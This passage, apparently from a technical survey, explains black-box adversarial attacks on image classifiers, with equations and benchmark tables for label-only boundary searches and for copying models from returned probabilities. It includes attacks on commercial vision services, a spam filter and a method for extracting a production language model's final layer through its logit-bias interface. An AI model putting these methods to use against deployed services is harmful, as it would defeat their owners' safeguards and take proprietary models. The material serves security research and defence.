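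Random noise in the scores causes a similar problem. If each reply has independent noise with standard deviation $s$, the error in a two-sided difference has a standard deviation of $s/(\sqrt{2}\,h)$. With $s = 0.001$ and ZOO's step of 0.0001, this is about 7, while the true slope of the probability for the first pixel is 0.48. With a step of 0.1, it is 0.007. In random search, a reply that is low by chance becomes the best score so far, and the attacker may then reject squares that really help. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defence of this kind, which multiplies the logits by a random factor. However, randomness alone does not guarantee robustness. One earlier defence averaged the model's output over random points near the input, and appeared to keep 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet under a gradient attack, but Square Attack reduced this to 0.4%.

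That defence is an example of gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless without removing the model's errors. Estimating the gradient from queries often fails, as computing it does, because the slope near the image is flat or points the wrong way. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on digit classifiers trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks, using an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5 instead. A gradient attack with full access to the model and 100 random restarts left accuracy at 36.0%, and Bandits left it at 32.4%. Square Attack, which compares images that are further apart, left it at 2.4%. So an attack that uses only scores can sometimes do better than a standard attack with access to all the parameters.

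Scores give no such advantage against a model that is actually robust. Krone and colleagues attacked one of the most robust public CIFAR-10 classifiers on 100 images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and up to 10,000 queries per image. RIBA succeeded on 18% of the images, the same rate as a gradient attack with full access to the model and the same number of steps.

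## Attacking with labels alone by searching along the decision boundary

An attacker who sees only labels can also attack the target without training a substitute model. The attacker starts with an image that the target already misclassifies, however different it looks from the original, and moves it towards the original along the decision boundary, because small changes flip the label only near the boundary.

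Reaching the boundary takes few queries. The attacker queries the midpoint of the line between the misclassified image and the original, keeps the half where the label changes, and repeats. Twenty queries of this binary search locate the boundary to within a millionth of the line's length.

Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) is an early theoretical study of how to find a classifier's boundary with yes-or-no queries. Brendel and colleagues point out that such early methods work only for linear classifiers and others with similarly simple, convex class regions. A linear classifier's boundary is flat, so a few points on it determine the rest. For the four-pixel cat-or-dog model from earlier, four well-spread points are enough. A neural network's boundary is curved, and the attacker can learn only the part near the current image.

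### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues introduced the first attack that searches along the boundary of a neural network for natural photographs. An untargeted Boundary Attack starts from random pixels, and a targeted one from any picture that the model puts in the chosen class. The attacker then repeats three steps:

1. Move the image a short way in a random direction, while staying at the same distance from the original.
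2. Query the target, and undo the move if the image has lost its wrong label.
3. Otherwise, move the image slightly towards the original and query again. Keep this move only if the label is still wrong.

The attacker adjusts both step sizes during the attack. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways move, about half of these moves should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too sharply for the step size, so the attacker shortens the step. The attack ends when the steps towards the original have shrunk to almost zero.

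The final changes are about as small as those of full-access attacks, but finding them takes far more computation. The next table shows results for untargeted attacks on the ImageNet network ResNet-50. DeepFool is a full-access attack that treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary. A forward pass computes one prediction, so it equals one query for a black-box attacker.

| Attack | Median squared change per pixel | Forward passes | Backward passes |
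|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.000000075 | 7 | 37 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.00000022 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.00000010 | 1,200,000 | 0 |

An attacker who wants only a change that people won't notice can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, Brendel and colleagues started from a picture of a dalmatian and moved it towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries the picture clearly showed a cat, with no trace of the dog, but the network still classified it as a dalmatian.

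They also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognizes more than 500 brands and one that recognizes more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the top name. Some changes were as small as those on ImageNet networks, but most had a mean squared size between 0.001 and 0.01, so the typical change to a pixel was 100 to 300 times larger than on ResNet-50. Some of the images looked slightly noisy. The paper shows five images per model and gives no success rate, so it shows that the attack can work on a commercial service but not how reliably.

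### Making a score out of labels

Ilyas and colleagues instead used labels to build a substitute for the missing score. The attacker adds random noise to the current image many times and counts how often the target still returns the chosen class $t$. With a single label per query, the proxy score is in effect

$$\hat S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{label}(x + \mu\delta_i) = t\big]$$

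where each entry of $\delta_i$ is a random number between −1 and 1, and the bracket counts 1 if the label is $t$ and 0 otherwise. If the target returns a ranked list of labels, a noisy copy earns more points the higher $t$ appears on it.

The proxy works because the share of noisy copies with the target label changes gradually, even though the label itself changes abruptly. Suppose the attacker wants the four-pixel model to return "dog", which it does when $z$ is below zero, and uses Ilyas and colleagues' noise level of $\mu = 0.001$. The model labels 66% of noisy copies "dog" at $z = -0.001$ and 80% at $z = -0.002$. The attacker must stay very close to the boundary, because beyond $z = -0.007$ the share is 100% and the proxy no longer shows whether a change helped.

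Ilyas and colleagues used this proxy in their attack for partial scores, which starts from a picture of the chosen class and gradually moves it towards the original. They used 50 noisy copies for each proxy score and 50 scores for each gradient estimate, so each estimate took 2,500 queries. Against Inception-v3, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, the attack reached the chosen class for 90% of 100 photographs. It took a median of 2.7 million queries, about 54 times as many as when the attack could see the top class's score.

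### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards any random move that restores the correct label, without using the information that the move provides. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both successful and unsuccessful moves to estimate the direction that leads away from the correct class. Let $\phi(x)$ be +1 if the target returns a label that the attacker wants and −1 otherwise. Each round of the attack has three parts.

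**Binary search.** The attacker searches between the current misclassified image and the original for a point $x_t$ just on the misclassified side of the boundary. The required precision increases with the number of entries in the image, $d$. For the $\ell_2$ norm, the search takes about 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for a 224 × 224 photograph.

**Direction.** The attacker draws $B$ random directions $u_b$ of length 1, queries the target a small distance $\delta$ along each, and computes

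$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\,u_b$$

A direction counts positively if it keeps a label the attacker wants and negatively if it doesn't. The attacker starts with 100 directions and increases the number in proportion to the square root of the round number $t$. The distance $\delta$ is the distance between the current image and the original, divided by $d$.

**Step.** The attacker moves along $\hat g$, starting with a step length of

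$$\xi_t = \frac{\|x_t - x\|_2}{\sqrt{t}}$$

where $x$ is the original. If the new image does not have a wanted label, the attacker halves the step until it does. The next binary search then pulls the image back towards the original. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the attacker uses only the signs of $\hat g$ and moves back by clipping each pixel.

The four-pixel model shows why a step away from the correct class can bring the image closer to the original. The original is again $(0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4)$, a "cat", and the attacker starts from $(0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 1.0)$, which the model labels "dog".

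- The binary search ends at $(0.5, 0.2, 0.42, 0.52)$, at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.176 from the original.
- To keep the arithmetic simple, the attacker raises one pixel at a time instead of using random directions. The labels are "cat", "dog", "cat" and "dog", so the estimated direction is $(-1, 1, -1, 1)$, up to its length. The true direction is $(-2, 3, -1, 1)$, and the cosine between them is 0.90.
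- A step of length 0.176 leads to about $(0.41, 0.29, 0.33, 0.61)$, which is still a "dog".
- The second binary search reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.133.

The nearest point on the boundary is 0.103 away, so one round has removed more than half of the excess.

### What the theorems guarantee

If $S$ is the target's underlying margin, positive for wanted labels and zero on the boundary, Chen and colleagues prove that at a boundary point

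$$\cos\angle\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g],\, \nabla S(x_t)\big) \ge 1 - \frac{9}{8}\left(\frac{d\,\delta\,L}{\|\nabla S(x_t)\|_2}\right)^2$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient changes from place to place. As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, the right side approaches 1, so the expected estimate points in exactly the right direction. The bound depends on the product $d\,\delta$, so larger images need a smaller $\delta$.

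This result is about the average over all possible random draws, and a single estimate can be far less accurate. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive an approximate formula for the expected cosine. For a point exactly on the boundary and a target that always answers consistently, it reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \pi(d-1)/(2B)}}$$

With 100 queries, this gives 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.02 for a 224 × 224 photograph. The attack still makes progress with such rough estimates, but it needs many more rounds on large images.

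The binary search also never lands exactly on the boundary, so the random directions can split unevenly between +1 and −1. If 70 of 100 directions return +1 and 30 return −1, the average $\phi$ is 0.4, and the sum of the directions weighted by $\phi$ contains a large random part unrelated to the boundary's direction. The attacker therefore subtracts the average from every $\phi$ before summing. Chen and colleagues prove that this reduces the variance whenever the split is uneven enough.

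Another theorem shows that the whole attack converges to a point where the line from the original input meets the boundary at a right angle, but it assumes two classes, a smooth boundary and access to the true gradient. This point need not be the closest one, because a curved boundary can have several such points. The proof also requires step lengths that shrink slightly faster than the $1/\sqrt{t}$ rate HopSkipJump uses, so the theorem supports the attack's design but does not fully apply to it.

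### Results against the Boundary Attack

The table gives the median $\ell_2$ distance between the original and altered images after a fixed number of queries. The targets are a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet.

| Data and goal | Boundary Attack, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | HopSkipJump, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
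| CIFAR-10, chosen class | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, chosen class | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump's distance of 0.56 on CIFAR-10 means a change of less than 3 per pixel on the 255-point scale. With 5,000 queries, it found smaller changes than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000, on both datasets and for both goals. Its lead is also large under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, but the Boundary Attack was designed only for $\ell_2$.

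Targeted attacks on ImageNet are much harder. After 1,000 queries, the median image still differed from the original by about 47 per pixel on the 255-point scale, which anyone would notice. After 20,000 queries the difference was about 7, compared with less than 1 for untargeted attacks. The starting image is part of the problem. A targeted attack begins at an arbitrary picture of the chosen class, and Chen and colleagues suspect that some of these pictures lead it into a poor local minimum. (The ImageNet figures come from only 100 photographs in ten classes.)

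On CIFAR-10, a targeted HopSkipJump attack took 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match the average distance of 0.33 achieved by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has full access to the model. On ImageNet, it did not match the Carlini–Wagner attack's average distance of 0.96 within 25,000 queries.

### Searching over directions

Ray search treats the problem as a choice of direction. The attacker imagines a ray from the original image $x$ in the direction $\theta$ and measures how far along it the label changes:

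$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : x + \lambda\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|} \text{ has a wanted label}\right\}$$

The best direction is the one with the smallest distance $g$ to the decision boundary. Finding it means minimizing a number that usually changes smoothly, so attackers who see only labels can use methods designed for scores. The Opt attack, from 2019, estimates the gradient of $g$ by measuring how the distance changes when the direction does. Each distance requires a binary search, which uses many queries. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the Opt attack's median distance after 1,000 queries was 2.07, smaller than the Boundary Attack's but almost four times HopSkipJump's.

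Its successor, Sign-OPT, asks only whether a new direction is better than the current one, and a single query can answer that. Suppose the boundary is at distance $g(\theta)$ in the current direction. The attacker changes the direction slightly to $\theta + \epsilon u$ and queries the image at the same distance:

$$x + g(\theta)\,\frac{\theta + \epsilon u}{\|\theta + \epsilon u\|}$$

If the label is one that the attacker wants, the new ray has already crossed the boundary, and the new direction is at least as good. If not, the boundary is probably further away. (The ray could also have passed through a small misclassified region and out again, but this is unlikely for a small change of direction.)

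Sign-OPT typically compares 200 random changes in this way, according to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It gives each change a plus or minus sign, adds them up, much as HopSkipJump does, and updates the direction. The comparisons take 200 queries, while measuring all 200 distances with 20-query binary searches would take 4,000.

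RayS, from 2020, is an $\ell_\infty$ attack that doesn't estimate a gradient. Like Square Attack, it tries only changes that move every pixel by the same amount, up or down. The attacker starts with every pixel moving up, reverses the direction in one half of the image and then the other, and keeps a reversal only if it shortens the distance to the boundary. The attacker then does the same with quarters of the image, eighths and so on.

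On the four-pixel model, raising every pixel changes the label at a distance of 0.4. Flipping either half of the signs doesn't shorten this distance. Flipping only the first sign reduces it to 0.08, and flipping the third as well reduces it to 0.057, the smallest possible $\ell_\infty$ change for this image. The attacker has now found the signs of all four weights from labels alone.

### Faster label-only attacks since 2025

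Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add momentum to Sign-OPT in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. Their attack, ARS-OPT, uses earlier steps to predict where the search direction is heading and estimates the gradient there. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs against Inception-v4, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer. The table gives mean $\ell_2$ distances. QEBA is a version of HopSkipJump that draws its random directions from a smaller space, for example by leaving out fine detail.

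| Attack | Inception-v4, any wrong class, 10,000 queries | Inception-v4, chosen class, 20,000 | Swin, any wrong class, 10,000 | Swin, chosen class, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 11.65 | 19.52 | 10.64 | 12.75 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| QEBA | 3.66 | 9.25 | 7.02 | 8.91 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT, smaller space | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |

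Momentum helps most in targeted attacks. In the untargeted attack on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT. Searching a smaller space, with 9,408 dimensions instead of 268,203, made a bigger difference than momentum on that network. This fits the cosine formula for HopSkipJump, in which fewer dimensions make each estimate more accurate. Xu and colleagues prove that an idealized version of their attack converges faster than Sign-OPT, but the proof assumes that $g$ is convex, which may not be true for a neural network.

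Against CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, ARS-OPT succeeded on 30.7% of images within 10,000 queries, compared with 19.4% for Sign-OPT. An attack counted as a success if the average change was at most about 8 per pixel on the 255-point scale. Xu and colleagues got their best results, including 78.8% on CLIP, by also using gradients from substitute models.

Other recent work focuses on the starting direction. Liu and colleagues' untargeted DPAttack begins with noise that has the same mixture of coarse and fine patterns as the photograph. The attacker computes this noise from the photograph without queries and uses only its signs as the starting direction. Along this direction, ResNet-50's label changed at a median $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.069, compared with 0.341 for ordinary Gaussian noise and 0.533 for RayS's starting direction. The attacker then flips signs as in RayS,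 but in groups that follow the patterns in the noise.

The next table shows how often untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded on 200 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 0.05. ADBA is a version of RayS that compares two flips at a time.

| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
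| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures for HopSkipJump look too low. In Chen and colleagues' own test on a ResNet-50, the median $\ell_\infty$ distance after 5,000 queries was 0.017, so more than half of the attacks would have succeeded at a budget of 0.05. Different settings may explain the gap, such as the newer test using the $\ell_2$ version. DPAttack's lead over RayS and ADBA is better evidence, because all three attacks search for the same kind of change.

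On a large CLIP model, DPAttack succeeded 39.5% of the time with 50 queries and 78.5% with 1,000, while ADBA reached 7.5% and 61.0%. Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services with a budget of 0.05.

| Service | ADBA, success | DPAttack, success | DPAttack, average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 100% | 20 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 100% | 19 |
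| Tencent | 33% | 75% | 20 |
| Baidu | 65% | 90% | 20 |

These numbers are very low for an attack that uses only labels, partly because any change of the top label counts as a success. Such services choose among many overlapping labels, so a switch between two reasonable descriptions may count. The budget is also large enough for patterned noise to fool many networks by itself, as the random stripes in Square Attack did.

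A good starting direction matters even more for targeted attacks, because a random one rarely leads to the chosen class. RayS starts with no information about that class, and in the tests in *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) it never succeeded in a targeted attack on ImageNet within 5,000 queries. GuidedRay starts with a picture of the chosen class and repeatedly rotates it, crops it, changes its colours or adds noise. Each variant gives a direction, the signs of its differences from the image being attacked. The attacker tests each direction with one query and continues with RayS once a query returns the chosen class.

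| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 5,000 | ImageNet, 1,000 | ImageNet, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 8.7% | 51.8% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| RayS | 14.1% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GuidedRay | 31.3% | 81.0% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

The budget was 0.03 on CIFAR-10 but 0.2 on ImageNet, where the changes are easy to see. Even so, GuidedRay failed on most ImageNet images. With 30 images of the target class instead of one, its success rate after 5,000 queries rose to 77.4%, so a label-only attacker benefits greatly from more images of that class.

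It is less clear how often one picture supplies a usable direction. Yuan and colleagues checked 200 distances along each such direction on ImageNet and report that 10.1% of the directions led to the chosen class. They also report that 47.2% passed the one-query test, which checks only one distance. The second figure should be lower than the first, and the paper doesn't explain why it is higher.

### Robust models and unreliable labels

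A label-only search fails when no adversarial example exists within the allowed change. Chen and colleagues attacked a digit classifier trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and HopSkipJump succeeded within that limit only 11.0% of the time after 50,000 queries. A gradient attack with full access to the model succeeded 7.4% of the time, so HopSkipJump's low success rate was not due to having only labels. On a CIFAR-10 model trained in a similar way, GuidedRay reached the chosen class for 5.7% of images in 5,000 queries, while the best older attack did so for 1.3%.

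All these searches also depend on queries close to the boundary. Chen and colleagues warn that a target could weaken the attack by limiting such queries, or by returning "unknown" for inputs with low confidence, which would replace the boundary with a wider zone. The queries closely resemble one another, which a defender could detect.

Random errors in the labels harm the binary search most. A search on a 28 × 28 digit takes about 15 queries, so if 5% of the labels are wrong, more than half of searches will get at least one wrong label. An early error makes the attacker discard the half of the line that contains the boundary, so every later query falls in the wrong half. The direction estimate is less sensitive because it averages over many labels. By the formula in *PopSkipJump*, the attacker needs about 1.2 times as many queries for an equally good estimate when 5% of the labels are reversed.

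Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced a share of the labels with random wrong ones and measured the median size of the changes made to images of digits. PopSkipJump, their version of HopSkipJump, models the chance of each label along the line as an S-shaped curve. It chooses each query to reveal as much as possible about the curve, and uses the measured noise to decide how many random directions to test.

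| Wrong labels | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three queries | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

At 10%, PopSkipJump used about 1.4 times as many queries as HopSkipJump, while repeating every query three times used about 3.1 times as many and gave worse results. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested PopSkipJump on several defences that randomize the classifier. It performed as well as HopSkipJump did on the same classifiers without the randomness.

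## Copying a model from its probabilities, and combining a copy with queries

An attacker can copy the target model once instead of querying it for every image. Papernot and colleagues made a rough copy using only labels. Probabilities allow much closer copies, and even exact ones for some kinds of model.

### Solving for the parameters

A logistic regression gives the probability $p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$. Undoing $\sigma$ leaves a linear equation:

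$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

The attacker knows $x$ and $p$, so the only unknowns are the weights and the bias. For an input with $d$ entries there are $d+1$ unknowns, and $d+1$ queries are enough as long as none of the equations follows from the others. Random inputs almost always meet this condition. The four-pixel model needs five queries:

| Input | Probability of "cat" | $\ln(p/(1-p))$ | Parameter found | Label |
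|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4256 | −0.3 | $b = -0.3$ | dog |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.8455 | 1.7 | $w_1 = 2$ | cat |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.0356 | −3.3 | $w_2 = -3$ | dog |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.6682 | 0.7 | $w_3 = 1$ | cat |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.2142 | −1.3 | $w_4 = -1$ | dog |

Rounding the probabilities to two decimals barely protects the target here. The same five replies then give weights of about (2.02, −2.90, 0.99, −1.04) and a bias of −0.28.

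An attacker who sees only the labels in the last column gets inequalities. For example, the final "dog" means that $w_4 + b$ is negative, which would also be true if $w_4$ were 0.2. Labels also cannot reveal the scale of the weights, because doubling every weight and the bias leaves all labels unchanged. An attacker who only wants adversarial examples doesn't need the scale, but still has to find four points on the decision boundary, using about 20 queries for each.

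### Query counts with and without probabilities

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied models trained on small public datasets, first using probabilities and then using labels alone. The table gives the average number of queries and how often the copy and the target returned the same label.

| Target | With probabilities | Agreement | With labels | Agreement |
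|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 100% | 827 | over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 | 100% | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Neural network, 20 hidden units | 5,410 | over 99.9% | 108,200 | about 99% |

For two classes, a more exact label-only method, which searches for boundary points along each dimension, took about 2,050 queries.

A neural network's equations are not linear, so the attacker cannot solve them directly. Tramèr and colleagues instead trained a copy by gradient descent until its probabilities matched the target's. Training can get stuck on a copy that fits imperfectly, but extra queries reduce the risk. Their largest network had 2,225 parameters and sorted census records into five classes. The copy agreed with it on 98.17% of test records after 1,112 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125. The copy could reach 98.17% with fewer queries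 than the network has parameters because each reply contains five probabilities.

Papernot and colleagues say this work needed 108,200 label queries to recover 2,225 parameters, but those two numbers come from different results. The 108,200 is an average over several networks, at 100 queries per parameter. At that rate, the 2,225-parameter network would have taken 222,500 queries. With probabilities, the attack took 5,410 queries, or five per parameter, so using labels alone took about 20 times as many queries and still gave a less faithful copy. Papernot and colleagues contrast the 108,200 with the 2,000 label queries they used to train substitutes with over 100,000 parameters. Their attack had an easier goal, since a substitute only has to supply useful directions for perturbing inputs.

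The two groups also attacked the same service. On Amazon Machine Learning, Tramèr and colleagues copied a classifier of small digit images with 650 queries, in 70 seconds and for $0.07, and the copy matched it on every test input. Amazon returned confidence values with 16 significant digits. Papernot and colleagues threw those values away and used 800 labels to train an approximate substitute for a model with larger images. In principle, probabilities would have given them the exact model for about the same price. In a regression with several classes, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is linear in the input, so 785 suitable replies determine a model of 784-pixel images. (This assumes that the service feeds the pixels to the model unchanged. Amazon's default settings sorted numbers into bins first, and Tramèr and colleagues had to locate the edges of the bins with extra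 queries.)

Decision trees have no such equations, because every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same confidence value. That value can identify the leaf. The attacker changes one feature at a time, and a different confidence value means that the input has crossed a threshold in the tree. On the service BigML, this attack recovered every path of a credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves in 1,150 queries. It also used the fact that BigML accepts queries with missing features; without such queries, it took 1,722.

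### Why probabilities train a better copy

An attacker cannot expect to recover a large network exactly, and trains a substitute on the target's replies instead. If $S$ is the substitute and $F$ the target, a common training loss is

$$-\sum_j F_j(x)\,\ln S_j(x)$$

For a photograph with the probabilities (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the loss is lowest when the substitute outputs the same three numbers. An attacker who sees only the label has to use (1, 0, 0) instead, and the loss keeps falling as the substitute approaches complete certainty. A photograph labeled "cat" right beside the decision boundary therefore gets the same training label as one far from it. Researchers call the probabilities soft labels and the single labels hard labels.

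Soft labels also show how quickly the model's probabilities change as the input changes. If a small change to the photograph lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.70 to 0.66, a substitute that fits both replies must show the same drop. This probably explains why probabilities helped Juuti and colleagues' adversarial examples transfer, even though they hardly improved the substitute's labels.

Probabilities can also greatly reduce the number of queries needed on harder images. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, a substitute trained on soft labels reached 88.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries. With hard labels, the same method had reached 87.8% with 200,000. Differences in the training setup may account for some of the gap. Probabilities are of little use, however, if the attacker sends the wrong inputs. Five other copying methods also received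 soft labels for 5,000 queries and scored between 10.7% and 13.4%, where guessing gives 10%. The paper attributes their failure to the images they sent, which were little better than noise with so few queries.

### A spam filter's scores

A product can leak its scores to outsiders unintentionally. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's public database of software flaws, describes such a leak in Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial spam filter. The filter wrote scores into email headers. By collecting these scores, researchers could train a copy of the filter's classifier and learn from it which features of an email earned a favourable score. According to the entry, an attacker could use this to write malicious emails that the filter rates more favourably.

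Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that the copying was possible but rates its severity as low (3.7 out of 10). The copied score was an intermediate value, which the product did not use directly to block spam. Most customers also ran a second engine that updated its scoring separately for each recipient in real time, and Proofpoint changed its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy would soon be out of date. Proofpoint is describing its own product, but these limits on the attack are plausible. Neither page reports how many unwanted emails a copy would have helped to deliver.

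Proofpoint told customers how to keep the headers from reaching outsiders and also let them remove the headers entirely. It said removing them did not affect how well the product worked.

### The last layer of a language model

A language model is also a kind of classifier, because it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used these probabilities to recover the last layer of models that OpenAI was selling at the time.

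The last layer turns a hidden vector of $h$ numbers into $l$ logits, one per token, by multiplying it by a matrix $W$. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. LLaMA, for instance, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers in its smallest version. The logits therefore cannot vary freely. If the hidden vector had only two numbers, every list of logits would be a weighted sum of the same two lists, however many tokens there were. The attack has three steps:

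1. Send more than $h$ different prompts and collect the logits for each.
2. Count how many of the resulting lists are independent. This number is $h$, the width of the model.
3. Factor the table of logits to obtain $W$, up to multiplication by an unknown $h \times h$ matrix.

OpenAI's interface did not return logits. It returned the log probabilities of the top five tokens, and let users add a bias to the logit of any token they chose. Adding a large bias $B$ to four tokens brings them into the top five, next to the token $R$ that would normally rank first. If $y_R$ and $y_i$ are the returned log probabilities of $R$ and one of the four, the difference between their original logits is

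$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

Each query thus reveals four logits relative to $R$, and the attacker repeats this with other tokens until the list is complete.

| Model | Finding the width | Recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada (width 1,024) | $1 | $4 |
| babbage (width 2,048) | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

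OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the gpt-3.5 models. In concurrent work, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

Hiding the log probabilities alone would not have prevented the attack. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can raise another token's bias until the choice switches, which is a binary search for a decision boundary. The best labels-only version Carlini and colleagues found took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times the 0.25 needed when the interface returned the top five log probabilities, and was slightly less precise.

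The researchers informed the affected companies in December 2023. According to their blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its interface after the 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited how users could combine a bias with log probabilities in one query, so the attack is still possible but more expensive. Anthropic had never offered a bias setting, so its models were not vulnerable to this attack.

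Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical use for a single stolen layer, which is a small part of a model. They also see no obvious way to reach the next layer, because the relation between layers is not linear. An attacker who wants adversarial examples would need the gradient through all of the layers. The result is better evidence that probabilities precisely reflect a model's internals than that stealing one layer is dangerous.

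Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, identified the number format that a model computes in from 20 log probabilities in a single reply. Each log probability differs from its original logit by the same constant, so the attacker looks for a constant that turns all 20 into numbers the format can represent exactly. They found that GPT-4 used 32-bit logits and GPT-4o used a 16-bit format.

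### Starting a query attack from a substitute's example

A substitute is useful even if its adversarial examples fail on the target model. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, first made a targeted example on several ready-made local models and tried it on the target with one query. If it failed, they used it as the starting point for an attack that uses the target's scores, because they expected it to be closer to the target class than the original image was. They tested this with NES and with AutoZOOM, a successor to ZOO that needs fewer queries and estimates slopes along random directions. They always aimed for the class to which the target gave the lowest probability. The table gives the average number of queries per adversarial example found.

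| Data | Attack | Transferred at once | From the original image | From the substitute's example | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AutoZOOM | 62.8% | 1,610 | 282 | 82% |
| MNIST | NES | 62.8% | 3,284 | 1,000 | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 1,203 | 276 | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | NES | 63.6% | 1,091 | 340 | 69% |
| ImageNet | AutoZOOM | 3.4% | 44,354 | 30,089 | 32% |
| ImageNet | NES | 3.4% | 18,797 | 14,430 | 23% |

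On the small images, much of the saving comes from examples that transferred at once and needed only a single query. The examples that failed to transfer also helped, as starting points for the search. Among the CIFAR-10 images that still needed a search, they reduced the average number of queries NES took from 1,632 to 934. On ImageNet almost nothing transferred, so nearly all of the saving comes from better starting points. The counts leave out the work of building the local models, which the attacker needs to have already.

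The choice of local models matters when the target has been trained against adversarial examples. Against such a CIFAR-10 model, ordinary local models saved less than 4% of the queries, while local models trained the same way as the target saved 21% with AutoZOOM and 32% with NES.

An attacker can also use scores to choose which images to attack first. After testing each image for transfer with one query, Suya and colleagues sorted the remaining images by how close the returned scores were to a misclassification. On the robust CIFAR-10 model, finding ten more adversarial examples in this order took 1,248 queries. It took 3,465 when the images were sorted by how easily they had fooled the local models, and 26,336 in random order. Sorting by the local models needs no scores from the target, so an attacker with only labels could do it and get most of the benefit.

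### Gradients from the substitute as search directions

Suya and colleagues also considered using the local models' gradients to guide the search, but found them almost perpendicular to the target's and did not pursue the idea. A local gradient with a small cosine similarity to the target's can still be useful, because gradient estimates from queries are themselves so poor. It is hard to decide how much to trust the local model's gradient.

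Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, use a substitute model to guide Sign-OPT, the label-only attack that searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest. The attacker finds the substitute's boundary along the current direction, which requires no queries to the target, and uses backpropagation to compute how changing the direction would change the distance to that boundary. The simplest way to use the resulting gradient is to include it among Sign-OPT's random directions, with the same weight as the others.

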